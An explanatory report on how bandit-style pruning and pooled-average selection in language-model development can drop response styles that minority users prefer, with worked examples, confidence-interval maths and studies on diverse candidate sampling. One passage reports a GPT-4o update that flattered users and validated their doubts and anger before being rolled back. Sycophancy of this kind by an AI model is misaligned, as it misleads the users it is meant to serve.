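# Early pruning in adaptive selection and the loss of minority response styles

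## How a selection process can lose a response style

Adaptive selection means choosing among options while still learning how good they are. Someone tries several options, collects feedback on each, and gives later trials to the ones that look better. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) traces the idea to medical trials, which aimed to get useful data with the least harm to patients. He also lists later uses on the web, such as choosing headlines, advertisements and page layouts. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use the same approach to decide how their models answer people.

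Selection partly determines a model's response style, which is a recurring way of answering. Styles can differ in length, tone, dialect, structure and the values they express, even when the task is the same. Two replies to a question about a mortgage can give identical advice, one in five bullet points and the other in four paragraphs of friendly explanation, and users differ over which they want. A minority style is one preferred by only a small share of the users whose feedback reaches the developer. Those users need not belong to any one demographic group, and the style need not be rare in the model's output. For example, a model may often write long, chatty answers that only one user in ten likes best.

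### Arms, averages and pruning

The usual mathematical model of adaptive selection is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. In the basic version that Slivkins sets out, an algorithm has K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which the algorithm does not know. It learns nothing about the arms it did not pick, so it has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying arms to find out about them) and exploitation (using the arm that looks best so far).

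Almost anything can be an arm. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes systems whose arms are prompts, training datasets or whole models. In this report, an arm is usually a response style, and the reward is 1 if the user approves of the answer and 0 if not.

The simplest way to score a style is by its pooled average, the mean of all users' ratings regardless of who gave them. Most bandit algorithms are designed to keep regret low, where regret is the reward lost by not using the best available arm from the start. One way to do this is pruning, which permanently removes a candidate from further trials, generation or training. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes a standard version called successive elimination. The algorithm tries every option the same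 number of times, drops those clearly doing badly, tries the survivors four times as often, and repeats.

Pruning is permanent, so a pruned style gets no more ratings and the algorithm can't correct a mistake. An algorithm that only shows a style less often still gets a few ratings for it, which it can use to correct a wrong estimate.

### Where each step sits

A developer choosing a style for an assistant might have the model generate candidate answers by varying the prompt or sampling many times. Users or paid raters see the candidates in trials, and a bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward the better-scoring styles and prunes the rest.

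Human ratings cost too much to collect for every answer, so the developer also trains a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give any response a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual recipe. Raters see two responses to the same prompt x and pick one, and the model fits a score r so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

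The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If raters prefer the first answer in 90% of comparisons, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, no matter who asks the question. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes all raters share one underlying preference.

A reward model lets the developer discard low-scoring candidates without asking anyone, sometimes before the response is complete (early rejection). In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Preference tuning then trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce responses with high reward-model scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it directly on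 the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The tuned model generates the candidates for the next round, so whatever selection removed in this round is harder to find in the next.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a working pipeline of this sort. The company tests many small training changes separately and combines them into one candidate model. It then runs automated evaluations, hands-on expert checks, safety tests and finally a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. It judges the A/B test by aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Here user trials come after tuning rather than before, but the pooled average still strongly influences the launch decision. In April 2025 the aggregate metrics looked good for an update to the GPT-4o model, though some expert testers had felt that something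 was off. OpenAI launched it because of the metrics. The update turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began rolling it back within days. The company failed to catch a bad style rather than to keep a good one, but both failures are easy to miss when the only measure is an overall approval rate.

### Two styles and two groups of users

In this invented example, style A is short and structured, and style B is longer and conversational. The figures are the probability that a user approves of an answer.

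| | Majority (90% of users) | Minority (10% of users) | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.685 |
| Style B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The pooled average for A is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.685, well above the 0.57 that the same calculation gives for B. The two averages would be equal if the minority made up about 43% of users.

Suppose the developer gives everyone A. Regret measured against the best single style is zero, because A is that style. But each minority user approves of 55% of answers, when their favourite style would have got 75%. If the developer could give each group its favourite, overall approval would rise from 0.685 to 0.705. All of that 0.02 gain would come from the minority, whose own approval would rise by 0.20. A developer who watches only the total could easily mistake 0.02 for noise. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity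 Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) calls the share of regret that falls on the smaller group "minority regret".

### Why developers prune

Pruning can still be reasonable because exploration can worsen a current user's experience for the sake of later users, as Raghavan and colleagues note. They also call exploration wasteful and risky in the short term, and it takes engineering work to run. In the example, each style B answer given to a random user lowers expected approval by 0.115, so 10,000 such answers mean about 1,150 fewer satisfied users.

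Many candidates, such as styles that ramble or slip in unsafe advice, are bad for everyone. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that, when all users consistently prefer safe behaviour to unsafe, a single reward learned from enough of their pooled comparisons will also rank the safe behaviour higher. When users generally agree, the pooled signal is fine, and pruning quickly on it does little harm.

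Pruning can also help a minority style that survives it. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates and a budget of 10,000 ratings. An even split gives each candidate 500 ratings, about 50 of them from the minority. If the developer instead drops 15 candidates after 100 ratings each, the remaining five end up with 1,700 ratings each, about 170 of them from the minority. But this depends on the early cut dropping the right 15 candidates.

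Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer typically finishes with several versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and has to discard all but one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, shortly before releasing Llama 4. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) stresses that outsiders rarely learn how many candidates a company discarded. They are even less likely to learn what those candidates sounded like.

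### A style the model never wrote

Style B can drop out of the pipeline at three different points, and a fix for one does little for the other two.

The simplest way to lose a response style is never to try it. If every candidate the developer samples is a version of A, B gets no ratings. A fairer trial or a better reward model won't help, because either can only improve the choice among the candidates sampled. Chen and colleagues find this limit in much of the work on choosing prompts with bandits, where the methods often assume a pool of prompts prepared beforehand and so leave little room to discover a new kind.

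The developer has to address the loss of a response style before selection, when building the candidate set. The developer may also have to do this again in every round, because preference tuning tends to narrow a model's range of outputs (diversity collapse), and a style that was easy to sample in one round may be rare in the next.

### A style that went before its users had answered

In another case B does enter the trials, but the algorithm prunes it while nearly all its ratings still come from the majority. The minority, a tenth of users, supplies only about a tenth of the ratings, and ratings are scarce. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark built on an AI assistant's logs, reports 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of 40,000 conversations, or 0.16%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, roughly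 0.6%. At the 0.6% rate, a developer who relies on these buttons would need to serve about 167,000 answers in style B to collect 100 minority ratings of it, assuming the minority rates as often as everyone else. Paid raters speed this up if some of them share the minority's taste.

Small samples are also noisy. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A cutoff between those scores would have kept one copy and removed the other.

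*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people learn what a model is good for and adjust what they ask. If the old model handled some kind of request badly, users will have stopped making it, so a short trial of a better model will contain hardly any such requests. A conversational style probably suffers from this more than a terse one, because much of its value lies in follow-up questions that users of the terse style have stopped asking. This is an inference, since the paper did not measure it.

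Collecting more evidence from the right people before the decision becomes final helps here. The developer can set a minimum number of minority ratings, recruit raters who are likely to care, or keep B at low traffic instead of deleting it.

In the running example, though, waiting for more ratings does not save B if the rule compares pooled averages. The rule might keep B after a handful of ratings, but it will certainly drop B after a million. Early pruning causes the loss of a minority style only if a later, better-informed decision would have kept it. That happens when the style's true pooled average is competitive or when the rule evaluates each group's ratings separately.

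### A style that lost on the average

The developer can therefore drop B even when every number is correct and shows that the minority approves of B at 0.75 and of A at only 0.55, because A has the higher overall approval, 0.685 against 0.57. Since the rule is working as designed, the only remedy is to select by a different criterion. Choosing one means deciding whom the model should serve, which no quantity of data will settle. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some robust compromise.

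*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn individual preferences because averaging suppresses minority views. The losses also add up, it argues, so someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and manner gets a model that is wrong on all three. Short of full personalization, a developer can keep both styles and let users choose, or train a separate reward model for each cluster of raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists several problems with clusters: people's preferences shift, group membership can be ambiguous, fine clusters have too little data, and coarse ones hide the differences they were meant to capture.

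The condition "every number correct" is also harder to meet when a reward model does the scoring. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports that the usual training ignores systematic differences between users, which biases even the estimate of the population average. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports earlier proofs that an optimally trained linear reward, which adds up weighted features of a response, can rank response b above response a even when everyone chose a. A style might therefore lose because the estimated average is wrong. The developer would then have to repair the reward model, since neither more ratings of the same sort nor a different goal would correct the error.

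The closest public case of a response style being dropped because few users chose it is the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn the model once before, then restored it after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. In January 2026 it announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The case differs from early pruning in that OpenAI retired an established product rather than cutting an option early in a trial, and it offered settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm in the newer models as a substitute. Fortune reported that GPT-4o's remaining admirers argued that the newest model, GPT-5.2, was not on the same wavelength.

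It is unclear how often real users split as neatly as the 90 and the 10. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates what a population of raters shares from what is particular to each rater. The method recovered individual differences planted in artificial data, but on two real collections of ratings, PRISM and Community Alignment, the individual part did not reliably help predict what people would choose. This result concerns individual raters under one set-up, so it does not rule out a group like the one in the example. However, a developer should look for such a group in the ratings before redesigning a selection rule around it.

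## Getting minority styles into the candidate set

Ratings can reveal a group's different tastes only if the raters saw answers that differ in the way the group cares about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss they are struggling with. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, both kinds of rater have to choose on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and their choices don't show who would have preferred a religious reply.

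### Why more samples often bring the same style

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one at random. Developers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. In the formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, a temperature t turns each probability Q(x) into

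Qₜ(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ Q(y)^(1/t), where the sum runs over all the options y.

A temperature of t = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more even, and as t approaches 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

To get several candidates, a developer usually runs the same prompt several times. The runs are independent, so the second response is as likely to be in style A as the first was. If each response has probability p of being in style B, a set of n responses contains at least one B with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Raters usually compare at most four responses, and if p = 4%, a set of four contains a B only 15% of the time. The developer would need 74 responses to be 95% sure of getting one.

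Raising the temperature is unlikely to add many minority styles to the candidate set, because temperature acts on single tokens and a style is a pattern across a whole answer. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either language it covered. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), raising the temperature changed the format and length of the answers but hardly changed the ratings the models gave. Very high settings also damage the text. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model answering as members of different demographic groups still varied too little at high temperatures, and more of its answers became invalid.

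*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. Diversity rose with temperature, and it also rose when the model thought in a mixture of languages. At temperature 1, thinking in mixed languages gave about as much diversity as thinking in English did at temperature 2.

Adding more models helps only if some of them write B more often. Twenty-one models that each write B 4% of the time are no better than one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of that evidence.

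### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the answers people want with the answers models write. They began with an exploratory study of about 200 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants could describe their own reply if none of those offered suited them. Their preferences differed most along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put reason and individual choice first. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

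For the main survey, the researchers selected 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity hacks or for help talking to one's mother. They had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write short answers that differed along a named value dimension. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. For each prompt, the researchers picked three answers by hand, one from each pole and one balanced, and added the model's default answer as a fourth. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 per country, and each person chose a favourite answer to 20 of the prompts.

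A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each dimension was their average score. Positions clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants, and the disagreement was within countries rather than between them.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

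The 41% measures how far the two sets of scores overlap. It doesn't mean that the other 59% of people disliked what the models wrote. Americans picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. The main analysis excludes those choices because the default usually leaned one way, which gave that side a second option.

Leaving out default choices also makes each person's score noisy. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. Without the default choices, a typical American would have about three choices left per dimension, so few that someone choosing at random could easily score far from the middle. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance, and the 41% is a rough figure.

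Coverage, the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response in a given style, is more useful to a developer. In sets of four independent samples, averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If the chance per response were the same for every prompt, 15% coverage would correspond to the 4% chance in the calculation above. The 21 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so a developer should measure coverage again on the model in use.

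### Asking for responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with a single request that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the four responses one after another, so each can depend on those before it. The instruction doesn't name any value, but coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. Coverage of the other two values did not get worse.

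In one test prompt, a user who was procrastinating wanted to chat. Four independent samples from GPT-4o all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one welcomed the chat as a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested trying five minutes of work first, and the last praised slowing down.

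The instruction must have made traditional and survival responses more common, because negative correlation alone can't explain the whole rise in coverage. Suppose each of the four responses has probability p of being traditional. The chance that at least one is traditional can't exceed 4p, however the responses depend on one another, and independent sampling already comes close to that limit when p is small. Perfect negative correlation helps most at p = 25%, where it raises coverage from 68% to 100%, a factor of about 1.46. With the rates unchanged, it could have raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to at most 44%. A developer who knows which style is missing should therefore get much of the benefit by asking for it, even one response at a time.

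The exact wording of the prompt may matter little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling, which also asks the model to state a probability for each response, and found that it did no better overall than simply asking for many answers in one prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the evidence for homogeneity, but they also found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity.

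### What a model can learn from each set

To test whether wider sets help with training, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built to record disagreement (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person wrote an opening prompt, often about their values or a controversy, and rated up to four answers from different models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two answers per turn. The answers in these later pairs are more alike and have closer ratings, so the opening turns are the most informative about differences in style.

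PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which makes it useful for personalization research such as *PRISM-X* (2026). Its candidates also varied enough to show that people disagree. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the models shown.

Zhang and colleagues kept the opening prompts and made three versions of the dataset. One had four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, another had the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and the third had four negatively correlated answers from Llama-3.3-70B. A GPT-4o judge replaced the human ratings, picking the answer that best expressed a chosen value.

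The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards each value using four methods: putting ten preferred answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on preferred answers, DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. They measured how often the judge preferred the steered model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change. These are the results for DPO on the smaller model.

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
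|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The negatively correlated version gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size, all except prompting the smaller model towards survival values. Independent samples worked poorly even for teaching secular-rational values, which the models already expressed by default. Preference tuning depends on contrasts between answers, and four secular answers offer little contrast on that dimension. Fine-tuning on the PRISM answers still brought win rates of 60% to 65% for survival values.

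The comparison in which one model beats PRISM's 21 is uneven. PRISM's models date from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to express values. Comparing the two Llama versions is fairer, because the same model generated all the candidates and only the way of asking for them changed. For traditional values under DPO, that change raised the win rate from 49% to 81%.

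The same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, its accuracy was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors don't undermine the main finding, because the study tests whether a method can learn the judge's preferences, right or wrong, from a given set of candidates. That defence is fair, but it doesn't establish whether people who want traditional answers would like the steered models' answers. A high score from the judge also doesn't guarantee a usable answer. When the researchers set too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model, some GRPO models trained on the PRISM answers replied "no" to almost everything.

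The team then used negatively correlated sampling for a new dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The first turn of each conversation offers three negatively correlated answers and one default. At least ten people rated the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see disagreement instead of inferring it from ratings of different prompts.

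Recruiting the raters was harder than generating the candidates. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers later built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. A style can be in every candidate set and still get few votes because the people who like it are not among the raters.

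### Tone, format and caricature

Most of this evidence concerns the values an answer expresses, and it may not carry over to tone or format. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared how answers differ within several preference datasets and found that PRISM's candidates differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in topic and values, with a fairly consistent style. Both projects gave raters the same instruction to talk about their values, so Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how each project generated its candidates.

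Asking for "diverse values" could therefore leave conversational style B from the running example as rare as before. PRISM has more variety in tone, but its word limit makes it a poor source of evidence on whether people like long answers. A developer who cares about length and tone should name them in the instruction. This will probably work because models follow such requests easily, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the wording about values.

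Prompting a model for varied styles can also produce caricatures. *CoMPosT* (2023), which examines how language models imitate groups of people, warns that caricatures hide the variety within a group. If a model writes every traditional answer as a sermon, a religious user may reject it and choose the secular one. The ratings would then count against traditional answers in general, even though the user objected only to a bad imitation. The survey reduced this risk by using answers that seemed equally plausible, but nobody checks each set by hand when a model generates hundreds of thousands.

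Even a wide and faithful candidate set may not reveal stable individual tastes. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions of people's choices in Community Alignment by learning, from only a few examples per person, how much each rater cared about particular features. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from individual terms on the same dataset or on PRISM. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method could detect a strong signal, but it could have missed weaker preferences. The two methods also describe a person's taste differently. Movva and colleagues weighted readable features of the answers, while Eldagla and colleagues weighted up to 20 shared directions learned from the ratings.

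### Building a set and checking it

A developer can start by listing differences between answers that users might care about. Good sources include complaints, written feedback, and a small study like the exploratory one above, in which people can describe the answer they would have liked. It helps to separate dimensions that usually go together. In the running example, a rater who picks B might like its length or its tone. Combining two lengths with two tones gives four answers, enough to fill one candidate set.

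The developer then asks the model for those four answers in a single request, naming the length and tone of each and keeping the advice the same. As in the Community Alignment prompt, each answer should make sense on its own, and none should open by announcing its perspective. Generating two or three versions of each combination keeps a style from being rejected because of one clumsy draft. Including the current default in some sets shows whether users prefer any of the new options to it.

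Before paying for ratings, the developer should measure coverage on a sample of prompts. With 200 prompts, an estimate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An AI judge can label the answers if people check some of its labels, but small errors add up across a set. A judge that mistakes 5% of A answers for B will label at least one answer B in about 19% of sets of four A answers. Movva and colleagues' method can also find differences that nobody planned. It uses a small neural network to sort the differences between paired answers into recurring features, then a language model to describe each feature in words. Neither step needs ratings.

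Finally, a few people who like the minority style should read the answers written for them. If they don't want those answers either, the developer can rewrite the instruction and generate the set again. This costs far less than collecting ratings of answers that caricature the style.

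## When an elimination rule drops a style

How long style B stays in the trials depends on the rule for dropping styles. Successive elimination sets a maximum chance of error and collects ratings until the evidence against a style is strong enough to drop it. Successive halving instead fixes the total number of ratings and drops half the remaining styles at set points, however uncertain the comparison still is.

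### Dropping a style when the evidence is clear

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard version of successive elimination. It puts a confidence interval around each arm's average, meaning a range that probably contains the true value. With styles as the arms, the steps are:

1. Put every style on the active list.
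2. Show each active style to one more user and record the rating.
3. Update each style's average and its interval, which narrows as ratings accumulate.
4. Remove any style whose whole interval lies below the leader's.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when one style is left.

The developer chooses an error probability δ in advance. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never removes the best arm and eventually removes all the others. The number of ratings needed to remove an arm grows roughly as 1/gap², where the gap is the arm's distance below the best one, so an arm with half the gap takes about four times as many ratings to remove.

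"Best" here means the highest average reward. In Slivkins's examples, each user comes at random from one fixed population, so with a 90–10 mix of users, the average is taken over both groups together. The theorem therefore guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule removes style B if the trial runs long enough.

The guarantee also applies only to the population in the trial. If a developer tests styles on early adopters in one country, the rule finds the style with the highest average among those people.

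### 558 ratings for the rule, 1,845 for the minority

A simple interval for ratings of 0 or 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After n independent ratings, the chance that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% interval with half-width

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

Two styles with n ratings each have separate intervals once the gap between their averages exceeds 2ε. Solving for n gives

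n = 2 ln(2/0.05) / gap² ≈ 7.38 / gap².

In the running example, the pooled averages are 0.685 for A and 0.57 for B, a gap of 0.115, so the rule drops B after about 558 ratings of each style. This assumes that the observed averages equal the true ones. In a real trial, B would be dropped somewhat earlier or later by chance.

About 56 of B's 558 ratings come from the minority. With so few ratings, the interval for the minority's approval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93 for B and from about 0.37 to 0.73 for A. The intervals overlap, so by the trial's own standard of evidence, it has not yet shown that the minority prefers B. The minority's approval of the two styles differs by 0.20, and by the formula, establishing this gap takes 184.4 minority ratings of each style. Only one rating in ten comes from the minority, so the trial would need about 1,845 ratings of each style in all.

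The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let s be the minority's share of the ratings, g the pooled gap and d the minority's own gap. The rule drops B after 7.38/g² ratings, of which the minority has given s × 7.38/g². Establishing the minority's preference takes 7.38/d² of its ratings. Pruning therefore comes too early to learn what the minority wants when

s × d² < g².

In the example, 0.1 × 0.20² is 0.004, well below 0.115², which is about 0.013. The constant 7.38 cancels out, so a stricter confidence level delays both events by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Hoeffding's intervals are wider than necessary because they allow for the largest possible variation in ratings. Tighter intervals shorten both waits by similar factors.

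The pooled gap depends on the size of the minority. If each group's approval rates stay the same and only the minority's share changes, the two waits are equal at a share of about 18%. Below that, the rule drops B before the trial has established what the minority wants. Between 18% and 43%, the trial establishes this first, but the rule still drops B because B has the lower pooled average. Above 43%, B has the higher pooled average and the rule drops A.

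All of this assumes that the developer can tell which ratings come from the minority. If nobody records who gave each rating, the developer can learn only that 57% of users approve of B, even from a million ratings.

### When the evidence arrives in time

A stronger minority preference produces the same outcome at a 10% share, for example if the minority approves of 30% of A's answers and 80% of B's while the majority's approval rates stay the same.

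| | Original preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Minority approval of A and B | 0.55 and 0.75 | 0.30 and 0.80 |
| Pooled average of A and B | 0.685 and 0.57 | 0.66 and 0.575 |
| Ratings per style when the rule drops B | 558 | 1,021 |
| Minority ratings per style by then | 56 | 102 |
| Minority ratings per style needed to establish its preference | 185 | 30 |

With the strong preference, about 30 minority ratings of each style are enough to establish that preference, and the trial reaches that number after about 300 ratings per style. The rule keeps B for about 700 more, then drops it because A's pooled average is still 0.085 higher.

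With the original preference, a longer trial would therefore help by showing the developer that a tenth of users would rather have B. With the strong preference, more data wouldn't help, because the trial has already shown this and the rule doesn't use it. A pooled rule still drops B in both cases.

A minority with a 10% share could not keep B from being removed, however strongly it preferred B. If the minority approved of every answer in style B and none in style A, the pooled averages would be 0.63 for A and 0.595 for B. Because this gap is narrower, the rule would remove B later, after about 6,000 ratings per style.

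### Checking after every rating

The 95% in these calculations applies to a single look at the data, but successive elimination tests the data again after every round. Each test is another chance for a style to seem worse than it is. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, observe that companies often monitor A/B tests continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample, even though this is known to produce many more false findings. If a trial never ended, an ordinary 95% interval would be certain to miss the true value eventually.

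A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can recalculate the interval continuously and decide when to stop based on the data, without losing control of the error rate.

The price is wider intervals. For ratings of 0 or 1, a formula from Howard and colleagues becomes

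average ± 0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t),

where t is the number of ratings and α is the permitted error, here 0.05. With these intervals, the rule drops B after about 1,290 ratings per style instead of 558. By then the minority has given 129, but it now needs about 415 to establish its own preference, or 4,150 ratings per style in all. Both waits have more than doubled, and the minority is about as far behind as before. Howard and colleagues also offer tighter intervals that take more computation. These stay less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

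Slivkins uses an even wider interval, with a half-width of √(2 ln T / n) for a trial of T rounds. If T is 10,000, separating A from B takes about 5,570 ratings of each, or 11,140 in total, which is more than the trial provides. The rule would never drop B, but a developer who had to pick one style at the end would still pick A, because it would almost certainly have the higher average.

Wider intervals therefore do little to protect B. They do protect a style whose pooled average is close to the leader's, because narrower intervals can make a run of bad ratings look like a real difference. A developer who checks fixed-sample intervals every hour could easily drop a nearly tied minority style by accident.

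### Dropping half each round

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe successive halving, which other researchers had proposed for bandits two years earlier. For a trial of response styles, it works like this:

1. Fix the total number of ratings and split it equally between the rounds. Sixteen styles need four rounds, because halving 16 four times leaves one.
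2. Divide the round's ratings evenly among the surviving styles.
3. Rank the styles by their averages so far and drop the bottom half.
4. Repeat until one style is left.

With 16 styles and 10,000 ratings, each style gets 156 ratings in the first round. The eight survivors get 312 more each, the next four get 625 more, and the last two get 1,250 more. The method is attractive because it gives most of the ratings to styles that have done well. It also needs few evaluations, which helps when checking a candidate's score takes more resources than giving it another trial.

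The rule drops eight styles after 156 ratings without computing confidence intervals. At that point, a 95% Hoeffding interval still extends about 0.11 on each side of the estimate, and only about 16 of the ratings come from the minority. A style whose true approval rate is 0.02 higher than another's will rank below it about 36% of the time.

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving returns the best candidate if the budget is large enough and each candidate's score settles towards a final value as it receives more resources. An early comparison of two candidates is safe once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final values. The budget has to be large enough for this to happen before the cuts that matter. The developer rarely knows in advance how quickly the scores will settle, so the theorem doesn't help in judging whether 156 ratings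 are enough.

A guarantee that holds without such knowledge requires many ratings. Even-Dar and colleagues also designed Median Elimination, which drops the worse half of the arms each round, but first takes enough samples to limit the resulting loss in quality. To find a style within 0.1 of the best with 95% probability, it needs about 30,600 ratings per style in the first round alone. It can still drop the best style if a slightly worse one survives.

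Successive elimination and successive halving differ most when two styles are equally good. Successive elimination will probably keep both throughout the trial, because their confidence intervals keep overlapping. Successive halving has to finish with one, so it drops the other more or less at random. If a minority style is tied with the leader on the pooled average, the users who prefer it have a good reason to favor successive elimination.

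### An unlucky start

*An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) notes that elimination algorithms can't reverse a decision. An unlucky start therefore has more lasting effects than a lucky one.

Suppose a developer drops any style with fewer than 65 approvals in its first 100 ratings. A style with a true approval rate of 69% will be dropped about one time in six, and because it gets no more ratings, its low average will never be corrected. A style with a true rate of 61% will be kept about one time in four, but further ratings will bring its average down toward 61%.

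Researchers call this the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) credits the idea to his 2001 paper with March and shows that the effect doesn't require dropping an option altogether. In one of his examples, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero about 59% of the time. The bias arises even though the learner takes a plain average, because ten new results dilute a lucky start more than one new result dilutes an unlucky start.

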